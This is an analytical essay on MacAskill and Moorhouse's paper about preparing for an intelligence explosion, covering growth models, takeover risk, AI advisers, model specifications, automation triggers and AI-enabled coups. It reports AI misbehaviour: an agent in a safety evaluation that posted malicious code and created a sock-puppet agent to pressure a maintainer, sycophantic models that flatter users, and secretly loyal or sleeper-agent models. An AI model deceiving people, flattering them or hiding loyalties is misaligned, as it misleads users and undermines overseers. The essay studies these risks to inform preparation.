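# MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals for preparing for an intelligence explosion

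## Why the authors want preparation to begin before superintelligence

In March 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper of about sixty pages from Forethought, the research nonprofit where both work. The paper also serves as an agenda for Forethought's later research. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast growth in the total cognitive work that AI does, as AI takes over research, including research on AI. Along the way, AI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do almost all the cognitive work that people can do, and then superintelligence, far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field.

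MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper to argue that alignment is not the only thing about superintelligence that needs work in advance. A superintelligence is aligned if its goals and behaviour match what its designers or users intend. Many people who expect superintelligence think nothing else needs early work, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call the "all or nothing" view. They begin with a thought experiment about history, estimate how fast technology could move, list the problems that would follow and ask which of those can wait for AI's help. They end with things to do now, which they call AGI preparedness.

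MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The bombing of Hiroshima comes three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Decisions would probably get worse, because people would not think ten times faster and institutions would keep their old schedules. If those sped up equally too, history would run the same course, only faster. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the missile crisis, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that fast progress leaves no time to learn by trial and error, though they do not claim that it is worse than slow progress on balance.

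They use the term *grand challenge* for a development whose handling strongly affects how well the present and the future go. Their list has ten headings:

- AI takeover, in which misaligned systems disempower people
- highly destructive technologies, such as engineered pathogens, insect-sized drones and much larger nuclear arsenals
- concentration of power in one country, company or person
- lock-in of values, where a regime or an ideology becomes very hard to change
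- AI agents and digital minds (software beings whose interests might matter morally)
- space governance: who may claim asteroids and, later, other star systems
- competitive pressures that reward the reckless
- disruption of public reasoning, which AI could damage or improve
- abundance, and whether people share it
- unknown unknowns

### A century in a decade

How much extra research would it take to get a hundred years of progress in ten? MacAskill and Moorhouse answer with a standard model from growth economics, in which technology, *A*, improves at a rate that depends on research effort, *S*:

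growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here α is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work, and β reflects how ideas get harder to find as technology advances. MacAskill and Moorhouse follow the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in setting λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. In a steady state, *A* grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *S*. Research effort has been growing at about 4% a year, which gives technological progress of 1.25% a year.

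Ten times that pace requires research effort to grow by 40% a year, after an initial jump that raises progress to the tenfold rate. Since λ is 0.75, the jump has to be 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5-fold. Ten years of 40% growth then multiply effort by about 29, for a total increase of roughly 620-fold, hence the paper's figure of "600 or more". Without the initial jump, effort has to double about once a year, or grow about 1,000-fold over a decade.

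Research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that can't be sped up, such as drug trials on people, so MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. In a footnote, they reason that if cognitive work makes up 70% of the inputs to research and the physical inputs don't grow, cognitive work has to grow much more to compensate. The same calculation as before then gives about 7,400-fold, so 10,000-fold is about right and not especially generous.

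AI research effort is the product of the computing power used to train models, the efficiency of the algorithms, and the computing power available to run the trained models (inference). The two scenarios below cover the ten years after AI research effort matches human research effort.

| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | no growth | 2x a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5x a year | 5x a year |
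| Inference compute | 2x a year | 2.5x a year |
| AI research effort | 5x a year, about 10 million-fold in all | 25x a year, about 100 trillion-fold in all |

The aggressive column assumes a software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms behind AI and progress feeds on itself; the authors give that roughly even odds. The conservative column does without it and still exceeds the 10,000-fold requirement a thousand times over. (A later passage in the paper puts the low end at ten billion-fold, which does not match the table. The argument doesn't need it.)

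That spare factor of a thousand adds very little if the returns to extra thinking fall off sharply. In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a model, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, where progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort because most of the remaining work is waiting for experiments that have to run one after another. A 10 million-fold increase in effort then yields growth of 19.6% a year, compared with the 15% needed for a tenfold speed-up. That figure leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that the case is no longer clear once it is included.

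The timeline also starts only at parity, the point where AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought parity likely within two decades. Their evidence was that, as of early 2025, models outscored PhD-level experts on a set of science questions and matched specialists on machine-learning problems with a time limit of about four hours, while the length of tasks they could handle was doubling roughly every seven months. Those results are now out of date. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe rapid progress since then on tasks where success is easy to check, and a growing gap between performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents had written. This result bears on parity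 more directly than benchmark scores do, because parity concerns research as a whole. But developers replace these systems every few months, so the result may soon be out of date too, and the group plans to repeat the test.

### Which problems can wait

Even if the acceleration comes, a sceptic could argue that alignment is the only problem worth working on early. If superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over, and other problems, such as space law and digital minds, will no longer matter. If it is aligned, it will solve those problems better than we can, so they can wait.

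MacAskill and Moorhouse call waiting for superintelligence to handle a problem "punting". They accept punting in many cases, such as drug discovery. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, its discoveries will soon far exceed what chemists can find by hand today. The chemists' work can still help patients in the meantime, but it will not change where medicine ends up.

Some challenges arrive before superintelligence can help with them. AI that can distort public debate may come before AI that can competently govern such systems. A human power grab is a clearer example. People who already run a state or an AI company could use AI of some intermediate capability to take complete control. The authors think this is easier than a takeover by AI alone, because the AI would have willing human partners who already hold power, and so it probably becomes possible sooner. Superintelligence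 would then be controlled by the people who seized power, and nobody else could use it to restore the balance, so preparation can't be left until then. The authors mostly assert the comparison with AI takeover rather than demonstrate it, but their argument hardly needs it. The argument only requires that a coup become feasible before its potential victims have superintelligent help.

Other opportunities close early even where the problem comes late. States are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and those may shape the drone armies of later decades. The authors expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, a forecast based mostly on their correspondence with senior international civil servants; the last significant agreement is nearly sixty years old. Rivals have a reason to promise to share power only while neither knows who will win. Treaties also take years to negotiate,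 and people need time to learn a subject before they can judge advice about it. Politicians and chief executives tend to stay in post for years, so whoever is in office when the explosion starts may well still be there at the end.

The authors' remaining reply grants that superintelligence will do much of the work. What early effort can change is the help itself:

- **When it comes.** Collecting good data in a field could bring forward useful AI there by a few months, and during an intelligence explosion a few months is a great deal of labour. Governments may also have to clear their own obstacles to using it.
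- **Who gets it.** Access could end up with a handful of company leaders, with one country, or with nearly everyone.
- **What it is like.** An adviser can flatter a politician and serve narrow self-interest, or it can refuse and push back. Developers settle some of this in a model specification, a written statement of how their AI should behave, including when instructions or principles conflict.

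The sceptic's argument is also least rigorous here, because it works only if "aligned" means aligned with humanity's interests in general. An AI that does exactly what its user intends is aligned in the ordinary sense, and it would obey a user who wanted to become a dictator.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think preparation for nanotechnology can mostly wait. They expect nanotechnology to arrive late in the technology explosion, when much better AI will be available to deal with it, and they see limited value in preparing now beyond having a few people build up expertise. This conclusion depends on a guess about timing for which they offer little argument. They also warn that atomically precise manufacturing, the ability to build structures atom by atom, could produce most of the other weapons on their list, so a wrong guess would be dangerous.

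These arguments don't fully answer the first part of the sceptic's case, that preparation is useless if misaligned AI takes over. A good space treaty, for example, would help no one if the takeover came a year later. Preparation helps only in futures where people keep control, unless it addresses challenges that come before takeover or makes takeover less likely.

### If takeover is close

How much that matters depends on the odds of an AI takeover. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Eliezer Yudkowsky for the all-or-nothing view. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long treated misaligned superintelligence as the default outcome and an overriding danger. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on people's ratings of its answers and a new member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, estimated the danger in a series of public lectures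 in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano called the chance of a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth, and that people can no more stop them than a private citizen can stop the US military. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he put the chance for the coming year alone at about 10% and thinks AI labs should stop their work on algorithms right now.

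Part of his evidence was a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, which Field (2026) recounts in *'Sock puppets'*. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge, then created a second agent that posed as a user and pressed the human maintainer to accept the code. This is good evidence that current agents will deceive people who stand in the way of a task, but much weaker evidence for a timeline of three years rather than ten.

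Even a 50% chance of AI takeover would only halve the expected value of preparation that pays off if people stay in control. Putting alignment first requires a further premise, that an extra researcher would do more good by lowering takeover risk than by working on everything else. With three years left, that may well be true, since new treaties and institutions would barely have time to form. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond that the wider range of challenges is "alarmingly neglected", so early work there could go far. They also note that decisions made for the sake of alignment have effects beyond it. Merging all AGI development into a single project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it might equally give one group enormous power, which even people who work only on takeover would want to know.

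MacAskill and Moorhouse directly disagree with Christiano on one point. They suggest speeding up algorithmic progress now, so that less room remains for a sudden leap later, as one way to make an intelligence explosion more manageable. Christiano wants that work stopped. If the risk for the coming year is anywhere near 10%, the suggestion to speed it up is hard to defend.

### If institutions set the pace

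Kapoor and colleagues question the urgency for a different reason. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society transforms. Narayanan and Kapoor had stated this view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Kapoor and colleagues see predictions of a century's progress in a few years as a sign of technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck. In medicine, for example, they argue that AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, so the useful question is how to reform testing.

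MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that institutions are slow, which is why they are worried. The disagreement is about whether a new capability has to pass through those institutions before it can do harm. A new drug needs a regulator's approval, but a head of government could use a loyal automated police force without it.

The objection does expose a gap in the growth argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to the point about slow experiments by arguing that average progress is what matters, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation, even if medicine stood still. The arithmetic is right, but a decade of spectacular progress in mathematics would not in itself produce drone swarms or asteroid mines. MacAskill and Moorhouse do expect an industrial explosion to follow, with robots building the factories that build more robots, though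 they say it would start relatively gradually. The case for urgency is therefore much stronger for challenges that need mostly software, such as manipulation of public debate or a coup from inside an AI company, than for those that depend on rockets and factories.

The two camps' recommendations differ less than their forecasts. Kapoor and colleagues also want institutional reform, and they treat alignment as one defence among several. If they are right about the pace of AI progress, much of the preparation is still worth doing, but less urgently.

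### How cheap is preparation?

MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that an intelligence explosion may never come, although they think it more likely than not this century. They argue for preparing anyway because much of the preparation would waste few resources if it proved unnecessary, and waiting for certainty means starting too late. Their example is the if-then commitment, a promise to put certain safeguards in place if a test reveals, say, a dangerous new capability. Until that happens, the only work needed is designing and running the tests.

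The example makes the argument look stronger than it is. The paper also proposes spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, which is expensive whether or not an explosion follows, and considering legal rights for digital minds, some of which, the authors say, could make an AI takeover easier. Showing that preparation would waste little if no explosion came also doesn't answer Christiano, who is talking about a world that has one. In that world, preparing for everything else takes up the time of people who could have worked on preventing takeover. Lasting precedents can also be a reason to wait. If a space treaty from the late 2020s holds for sixty years, its mistakes will last as long, and its drafters would know less about what AI makes possible in space than people who took up the question later.

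## Getting AI advice into use and preparing governments

MacAskill and Moorhouse prioritize measures that improve decisions in general over measures for any single challenge. A well-advised government will cope better with both an engineered pathogen and a space treaty. General measures are also the only kind that can help with "unknown unknowns", since nobody can draft a law against an unforeseen danger. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they add that few decision-makers have recognized the possibility of an intelligence explosion, so one that came soon would catch most of them unprepared.

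General AI help is also useful to people who want to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of dangers includes AI strategists that work around the clock, find loopholes and play their users' rivals off against one another. A good policy adviser needs many of the same skills. The effect of these tools therefore depends heavily on which ones arrive first and what they refuse to do.

### Bringing useful tools forward

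MacAskill and Moorhouse want AI tools that check claims and arguments in real time, forecast better than any human, advise on policy, and tutor politicians to keep them informed. They think fact-checking organisations have little influence today because few people use or trust them, not because evidence is hard to find. Community notes on Twitter (now X), short user-written notes that add context to viral posts, seem to work better. AI could write such notes quickly, and it would respond patiently to someone who wanted to argue for hours.

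An AI forecaster could earn trust through its record on questions that later get a clear answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this trust could carry over to more controversial questions that are harder to check. This is the weak step, because a system with an excellent record of predicting elections might still give poor advice about a treaty, given the gap Kapoor and colleagues describe between checkable and open-ended work.

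AI could also negotiate. Some deals fail because a party would have to reveal a secret that would weaken its bargaining position, such as the lowest offer it would accept. Two AI delegates could share such secrets, report only the final deal and forget the rest. Both sides would need a way to confirm that the delegates had forgotten, which is a hard technical problem.

Three days after the paper came out, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, set out how to get such tools sooner. General progress in AI will produce many of them eventually, but people have some choice about the order. They describe three ways to bring a tool forward:

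- Collect the data, or write the surrounding software, for a skill that models don't have yet, so that the tool works as soon as they do.
- Build the interface and win over the users in advance, so that adoption causes no further delay.
- Persuade the people who will allocate computing power for automated research to give the tool an early share.

Getting a forecasting tool into use sooner might involve an archive of old questions with the evidence available at the time, a program that a ministry's analysts already use, and a promise of computing power from an AI company. Gaining a few months can matter because it can change the order of events. Suppose AI capable of mass manipulation arrives in March, and a reliable argument checker would otherwise follow in June. Bringing the checker forward by four months puts it in place in February, before the threat arrives. One group can often speed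 up a defence alone, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may need everyone's agreement.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that better AI will make some current work obsolete. Companies also have commercial reasons to build good AI research assistants and forecasters. Work outside companies probably adds most on tools that few customers would pay for, such as the AI Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose to help people reason about moral philosophy.

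Even one percentage point of a leading AI company's research computing power would probably be a great deal for a field as small as tools for public debate or diplomacy. For comparison, Soni (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, which is a separate category from these tools. The share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Both figures are low estimates, because Anthropic counted work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally.

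Forethought (2026) has since published essays on designs for particular tools. They cover collective epistemics (how groups work out what is true), strategic awareness, and "angel-on-the-shoulder" tools, which advise people as they make decisions.

### Whether the advice improves judgement

MacAskill and Moorhouse support their hopes for AI dialogue with an experiment that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. About 2,200 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect persisted for at least two months.

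This was striking because many psychologists had thought such beliefs were almost impossible to change by argument. But average confidence fell by 20%, which left many people still believing the theory. The researchers also chose which side the AI would argue, and the study's design does not show that the AI's persuasiveness depends on its being right.

Myra Cheng and colleagues studied a case closer to everyday advice in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use that model again.

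MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that users in an open market will prefer honest and reliable models, so that competition favours good advice. But Cheng's participants preferred the flattering model, which made their judgement worse. Newer models may flatter less, but the preference belongs to the users and will persist as models change. Politicians may be especially prone to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials choose human advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology.

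### Deciding in advance what AI should refuse

If the market won't reliably produce candid advisers, developers have to choose to build them. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want early work on model specifications, especially for rare situations with very high stakes. In their example, an AI is instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president, who gives an order that may be unconstitutional. Developers would have to decide how confident the AI must be before it refuses.

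MacAskill and Moorhouse don't settle how sure an AI should be that an order is illegal before refusing it, and both simple answers are bad. If slight doubt is enough, a company's software can block an elected government on any unsettled point of law, and constitutional law has many. If the AI needs near certainty, a president can get it to obey just by finding a lawyer willing to write a plausible memo. A better rule might depend on whether a mistake can be undone. Refusing to help troops close a legislature does little harm if a court later approves the order, while obeying could end independent courts.

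MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that AIs might refuse to help with intensely power-seeking actions even when those actions are legal. This would guard against a leader who first changes the law to permit them, but it would also let private companies decide which lawful government actions their systems will support.

Developers have since given partial answers. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, and tells it to refuse even if Anthropic asks. The absolute ban covers only flagrant cases, where Claude knows it would be giving such help or thinks this quite likely. The constitution leaves less clear cases to Claude's judgement. This partly answers the question about confidence, but the "quite likely" threshold still leaves a president considerable room to justify a request with a clever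 memo.

In the Model Spec it published in February 2025, OpenAI told its models not to be sycophantic. Two months later it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI put part of the blame on a new training signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which fits what Cheng found. So a good specification doesn't guarantee good behaviour. This also weakens the case for another benefit that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, that countries could make treaties more easily if they knew how each other's AI would act. They rightly make this benefit conditional on someone being able to verify that the models follow their specifications, which nobody can yet do with confidence.

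Forethought continued this work in 2026 with essays on AI character, including *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*. In a case like the president's order, a good citizen and a good assistant would act differently.

### Officials' access and expertise

In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse complained that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best models, although the public could. They wanted governments to revise or waive the rules that restricted access, sign confidentiality agreements with the main developers for future models, and start training staff. They also wanted governments to pay experts in AI policy, hardware governance and information security more, and to stop using hiring procedures that reject skilled applicants for lack of formal qualifications.

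Lizka Vaintrob developed the point in Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025). She argued that a government can't respond well to AI if it falls far behind the private sector in using it, but that adopting AI hastily creates new risks. She favoured steps that reduce both problems, such as hiring technical staff and modernising government data systems.

Government access to AI tools for ordinary office work soon improved. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, arranged for them to get ChatGPT and Claude for a nominal one dollar. In Britain, civil servants in a large trial of Microsoft's Copilot reported saving 26 minutes a day, although the Department for Business and Trade found no firm evidence of higher productivity in its own trial. Neither development does much to help with sensitive work, which is what MacAskill and Moorhouse had complained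 about.

In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse want officials to have the best AI, and they also want AI to refuse dangerous requests from the powerful. The government gave up one of the best models because of its developer's refusals, which suggests these two aims will sometimes conflict.

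The think tank RAND has studied government preparation on a larger scale. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six possible strategies and lists "no-regret steps" worth taking under any of them. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues for a human-AI ecosystem in which people keep real agency, and for a global security architecture stable enough for countries to build such an ecosystem.

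Both ideas reappear in RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, which recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, since nobody knows how AI will develop. The paper calls this strategy "Freedom of Action." In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) lists the five uncertainties on which the right choice depends, according to the RAND paper.

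| Uncertainty | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is serious danger close? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development grows |
| Can people and AI coexist stably? | Building and deploying AI looks better | Restrain or suppress development |
| Can countries cooperate on restraint? | Cooperative strategies become possible | Restraint requires coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead and keep it? | Acting alone may make sense | No country can dictate terms |
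| Can controls suppress AI programmes? | Deterrence becomes possible | Reckless developers can press ahead |

RAND's options range from developing superintelligence jointly with China to destroying foreign AI programmes. The most desperate is to build self-sustaining settlements where some people might survive. RAND's practical advice overlaps heavily with MacAskill and Moorhouse's: inform decision-makers, raise AI literacy, spread beneficial uses and write emergency plans. But RAND's authors want to secure an American advantage as well as humanity's survival, so they keep US dominance among the options, while MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the concentration of power in one country a danger.

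A country may also be unable to keep every option open. If it builds the means to destroy its rivals' data centres, it will find it harder to persuade them to pool computing power. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thinks current US strategy mostly resembles the pure acceleration option, like spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on brakes.

### A trigger point

Emergency plans need a signal to start them. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance is modest, people will never agree that something serious is happening. They propose agreeing beforehand on a clear trigger point that marks the start of the intelligence explosion, such as when AI has automated 50% of the labour of machine-learning researchers.

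Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closest to measuring this. It tracks how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and where computing power goes. To measure the first, the company used a scale from Epoch AI, whose researchers divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated the automation of each from 0 to 5. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from about 1% in March.

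How close this is to the 50% trigger depends on what "automated" means. Claude led 26% of the company's work that month, but it collaborated on more than 90% and did none of it fully autonomously. The 26% also comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers one company, whereas the trigger concerns the labour of machine-learning researchers in general. The trigger also needs a baseline. If AI takes over half of what researchers did in 2024 and they fill the time with new work, it is unclear whether AI has automated half their labour.

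Leading many tasks is also different from completing a research project. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to find a new training method as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had not seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempts achieved 15% of that method's gains. The study is early and compares agents with only one human invention, but it tests the ability that would matter most in an intelligence explosion.

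An alternative is to measure speed directly, since automating half of a job doesn't by itself make it much faster. If AI did half of the researchers' work instantly and they did the rest at their old pace, research would at most double in speed. Anthropic has met this limit, with human review becoming the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

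METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining how fast Anthropic was progressing. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively credited AI with 80% of the current acceleration. But estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when other companies' models were included.

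Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He uses a model in which software progress depends on research labour and on the computing power available for experiments:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With computing power fixed, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If computing power for experiments grows in step with labour, doubling both is enough. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power, so a good part of the speed-up should be credited to the extra computing power. If he is right, limits on computing power for research would slow an intelligence explosion more than METR's estimate implies.

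People could therefore dispute whether a trigger had been met, just when it was supposed to settle the matter. This has already happened on a small scale. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them much wider access. A trigger with serious consequences would need similar access for evaluators at every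 leading company, and a definition of "automated" that everyone had accepted beforehand.

### Who makes the decisions

Even with good advice and a clear signal, whoever is in charge still has to make the decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse want those people to be cooperative, humble, competent and emotionally stable, and to act for everyone's benefit. They think some politicians and AI company leaders are clearly more responsible than others, and that outsiders can help the more responsible ones. Investors can choose which companies to fund, customers can choose which products to buy, journalists can expose bad conduct, and voters can act on it. This is difficult because people disagree about which leaders are responsible, and ambitious leaders tend to claim that they are.

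Their most distinctive suggestion is a "union of concerned computer scientists", in which AI researchers would agree on red lines and refuse to work for any company or government that crossed them. Members would judge conduct against a list written in advance, which avoids some of the argument over character. The union works only if many researchers act together, because a company can replace one engineer who resigns, and the colleagues who stay may have fewer scruples.

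Researchers have shown that they can organise. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. But signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job, and the signatories asked a government to act instead of threatening to stop work themselves.

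MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that most of this influence will vanish once AI automates machine-learning research. Soni reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The poor results on whole research projects suggest that companies still need their human scientists. But if a bloc waited for the 50% trigger, it would be threatening to withhold work that AI could already half do, so its members would have to settle their red lines well before then.

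## Keeping power shared and delaying decisions that are hard to reverse

Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, who could check their power by refusing to obey. AI researchers who threaten to quit are using the same check. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that AI will remove it, and that whoever holds power at the time could keep that power almost indefinitely.

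### How a regime could become permanent

An automated army would not desert, and AI surveillance could find dissenters before they organised. Human officials change their minds and eventually retire, but a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep restoring its workforce from it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to scriptures and constitutions, which helped religions and states survive for centuries because people could copy the text unchanged. A copied model would preserve a regime's values better than a text, which later generations can reinterpret. The copy would fall behind newer models, so a regime with rivals would have to keep upgrading and risk changing its AI's values, but a world government would have no rivals to keep up with.

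AI could also make promises unbreakable. Two countries might program their automated forces to follow a treaty, or have "treaty bots" run by a third party enforce it. This could make a ban on biological weapons enforceable, but the agreement might also stay in force after both sides regret it.

Early claims on resources could also be hard to reverse. Russia expanded its territory about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and it still benefits from that land. Space offers far more resources, as the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. A company or country that got there first could dominate the rest without attacking anyone or making them poorer. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack, so the first division of the stars might never change. This is one of their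 more speculative claims, and they know of no standard work on the question.

### Spreading chips and data centres

MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, so that no single government or company controls everything that advanced AI needs. They also want many parties, within and across countries, to have access to frontier AI. Then, if a would-be dictator took over one country, the others would still have capable AI of their own.

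Chip-making is already fairly spread out, since the most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. But the location of a data centre doesn't determine who controls it. If an American company runs one in Norway, the Norwegian government could cut off the electricity, but it couldn't easily use the machines itself. Spreading data centres across countries would balance power only if host countries had a guaranteed share of the computing time and good models to run on it. It would also give thieves more places to steal a model from.

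### Three routes to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could seize power, even in an established democracy, using AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

A head of state could openly demand AI that obeys him personally. In one scenario, an army under pressure from a foreign rival rushes to buy robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the president, but nobody has settled which takes priority. The countermeasure is to train military AI to obey the law and to divide command so that no one person controls enough of it for a coup. Orders might need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. Each person's share would have to be small, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters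 could keep other forces from intervening. Generals have a reason to resist divided command because it is slower in a war.

The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive who has replaced his engineers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would make its successors loyal to him too, including the systems that armies buy. To prevent this, independent auditors would search for hidden goals in a model's internal workings, training data and training code. Companies would need security that even their own senior executives couldn't bypass, and armies would buy from several independent suppliers. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them, but methods for detecting secret loyalties still need a lot of work.

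The remaining route, exclusive access, doesn't require the army to use AI. Anyone with sole control of the best models could use them to design weapons in secret, or to plan political campaigns that no opponent could match. Forethought recommends giving the public access to the models' general reasoning and strategic skills where that is safe. Where it isn't, Forethought recommends giving access to many people inside the company, its auditors, and both the executive and legislative branches. Weapons research would need close government oversight. This does much to reconcile wide access with safety, but hacking remains a problem because people can use the same skills to find and repair flaws or to exploit them.

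A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors reply that many people would seize power only if an easy chance came along, and that some safeguards need other parties' consent to change. For example, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, but it can change suppliers, as the US government did when it dropped Anthropic. Contract terms therefore protect against a coup only if all the leading companies insist on them or the law requires them.

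### A bargain before the race is over

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever country reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything.

That depends on how much each additional share is worth. Suppose the value of a share *x* is its square root, so that the first few per cent matter most. For a country with a 20% chance of winning, a guaranteed 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while racing is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. Its stronger rival gets about 0.89 from a guaranteed 80%, compared with 0.80 from racing, so both do better by signing.

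More generally, a country whose chance of winning is *p* should accept any guaranteed share above *p*². This shows how much room there is for a deal at different odds:

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it should accept | Least the weaker side should accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

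The range of deals that both sides would accept narrows as it becomes clearer who will win. Once one side has won, it gains more by keeping everything than by sharing, so it no longer has an incentive to agree to share.

The advantage of a deal also disappears if value rises in proportion to the share. A guaranteed 20% is then worth 0.20, the same as a 20% chance of getting everything, so no deal can leave both sides better off, whatever the odds. A deal would still help if racing were dangerous. If the race had a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe that left both sides with nothing, the rivals' expected shares would fall from 80% and 20% to 72% and 18%, and avoiding the race would save the 10% lost.

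Most people are more cautious than a square-root utility function implies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites US government guidance for cost-benefit analysis, which puts relative risk aversion at 1.4, whereas the square root corresponds to 0.5. Taken literally, 1.4 would make ending up with nothing infinitely bad, so no country would ever stake its existence on a war, yet some have. The figure also describes people's attitudes to income, and a government that wants dominance for its own sake may care about the last 20% as much as the first.

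The same argument applies more strongly within a country. Almost nobody in the United States has a realistic chance of becoming its dictator, so nearly everyone gains from a rule against dictatorship.

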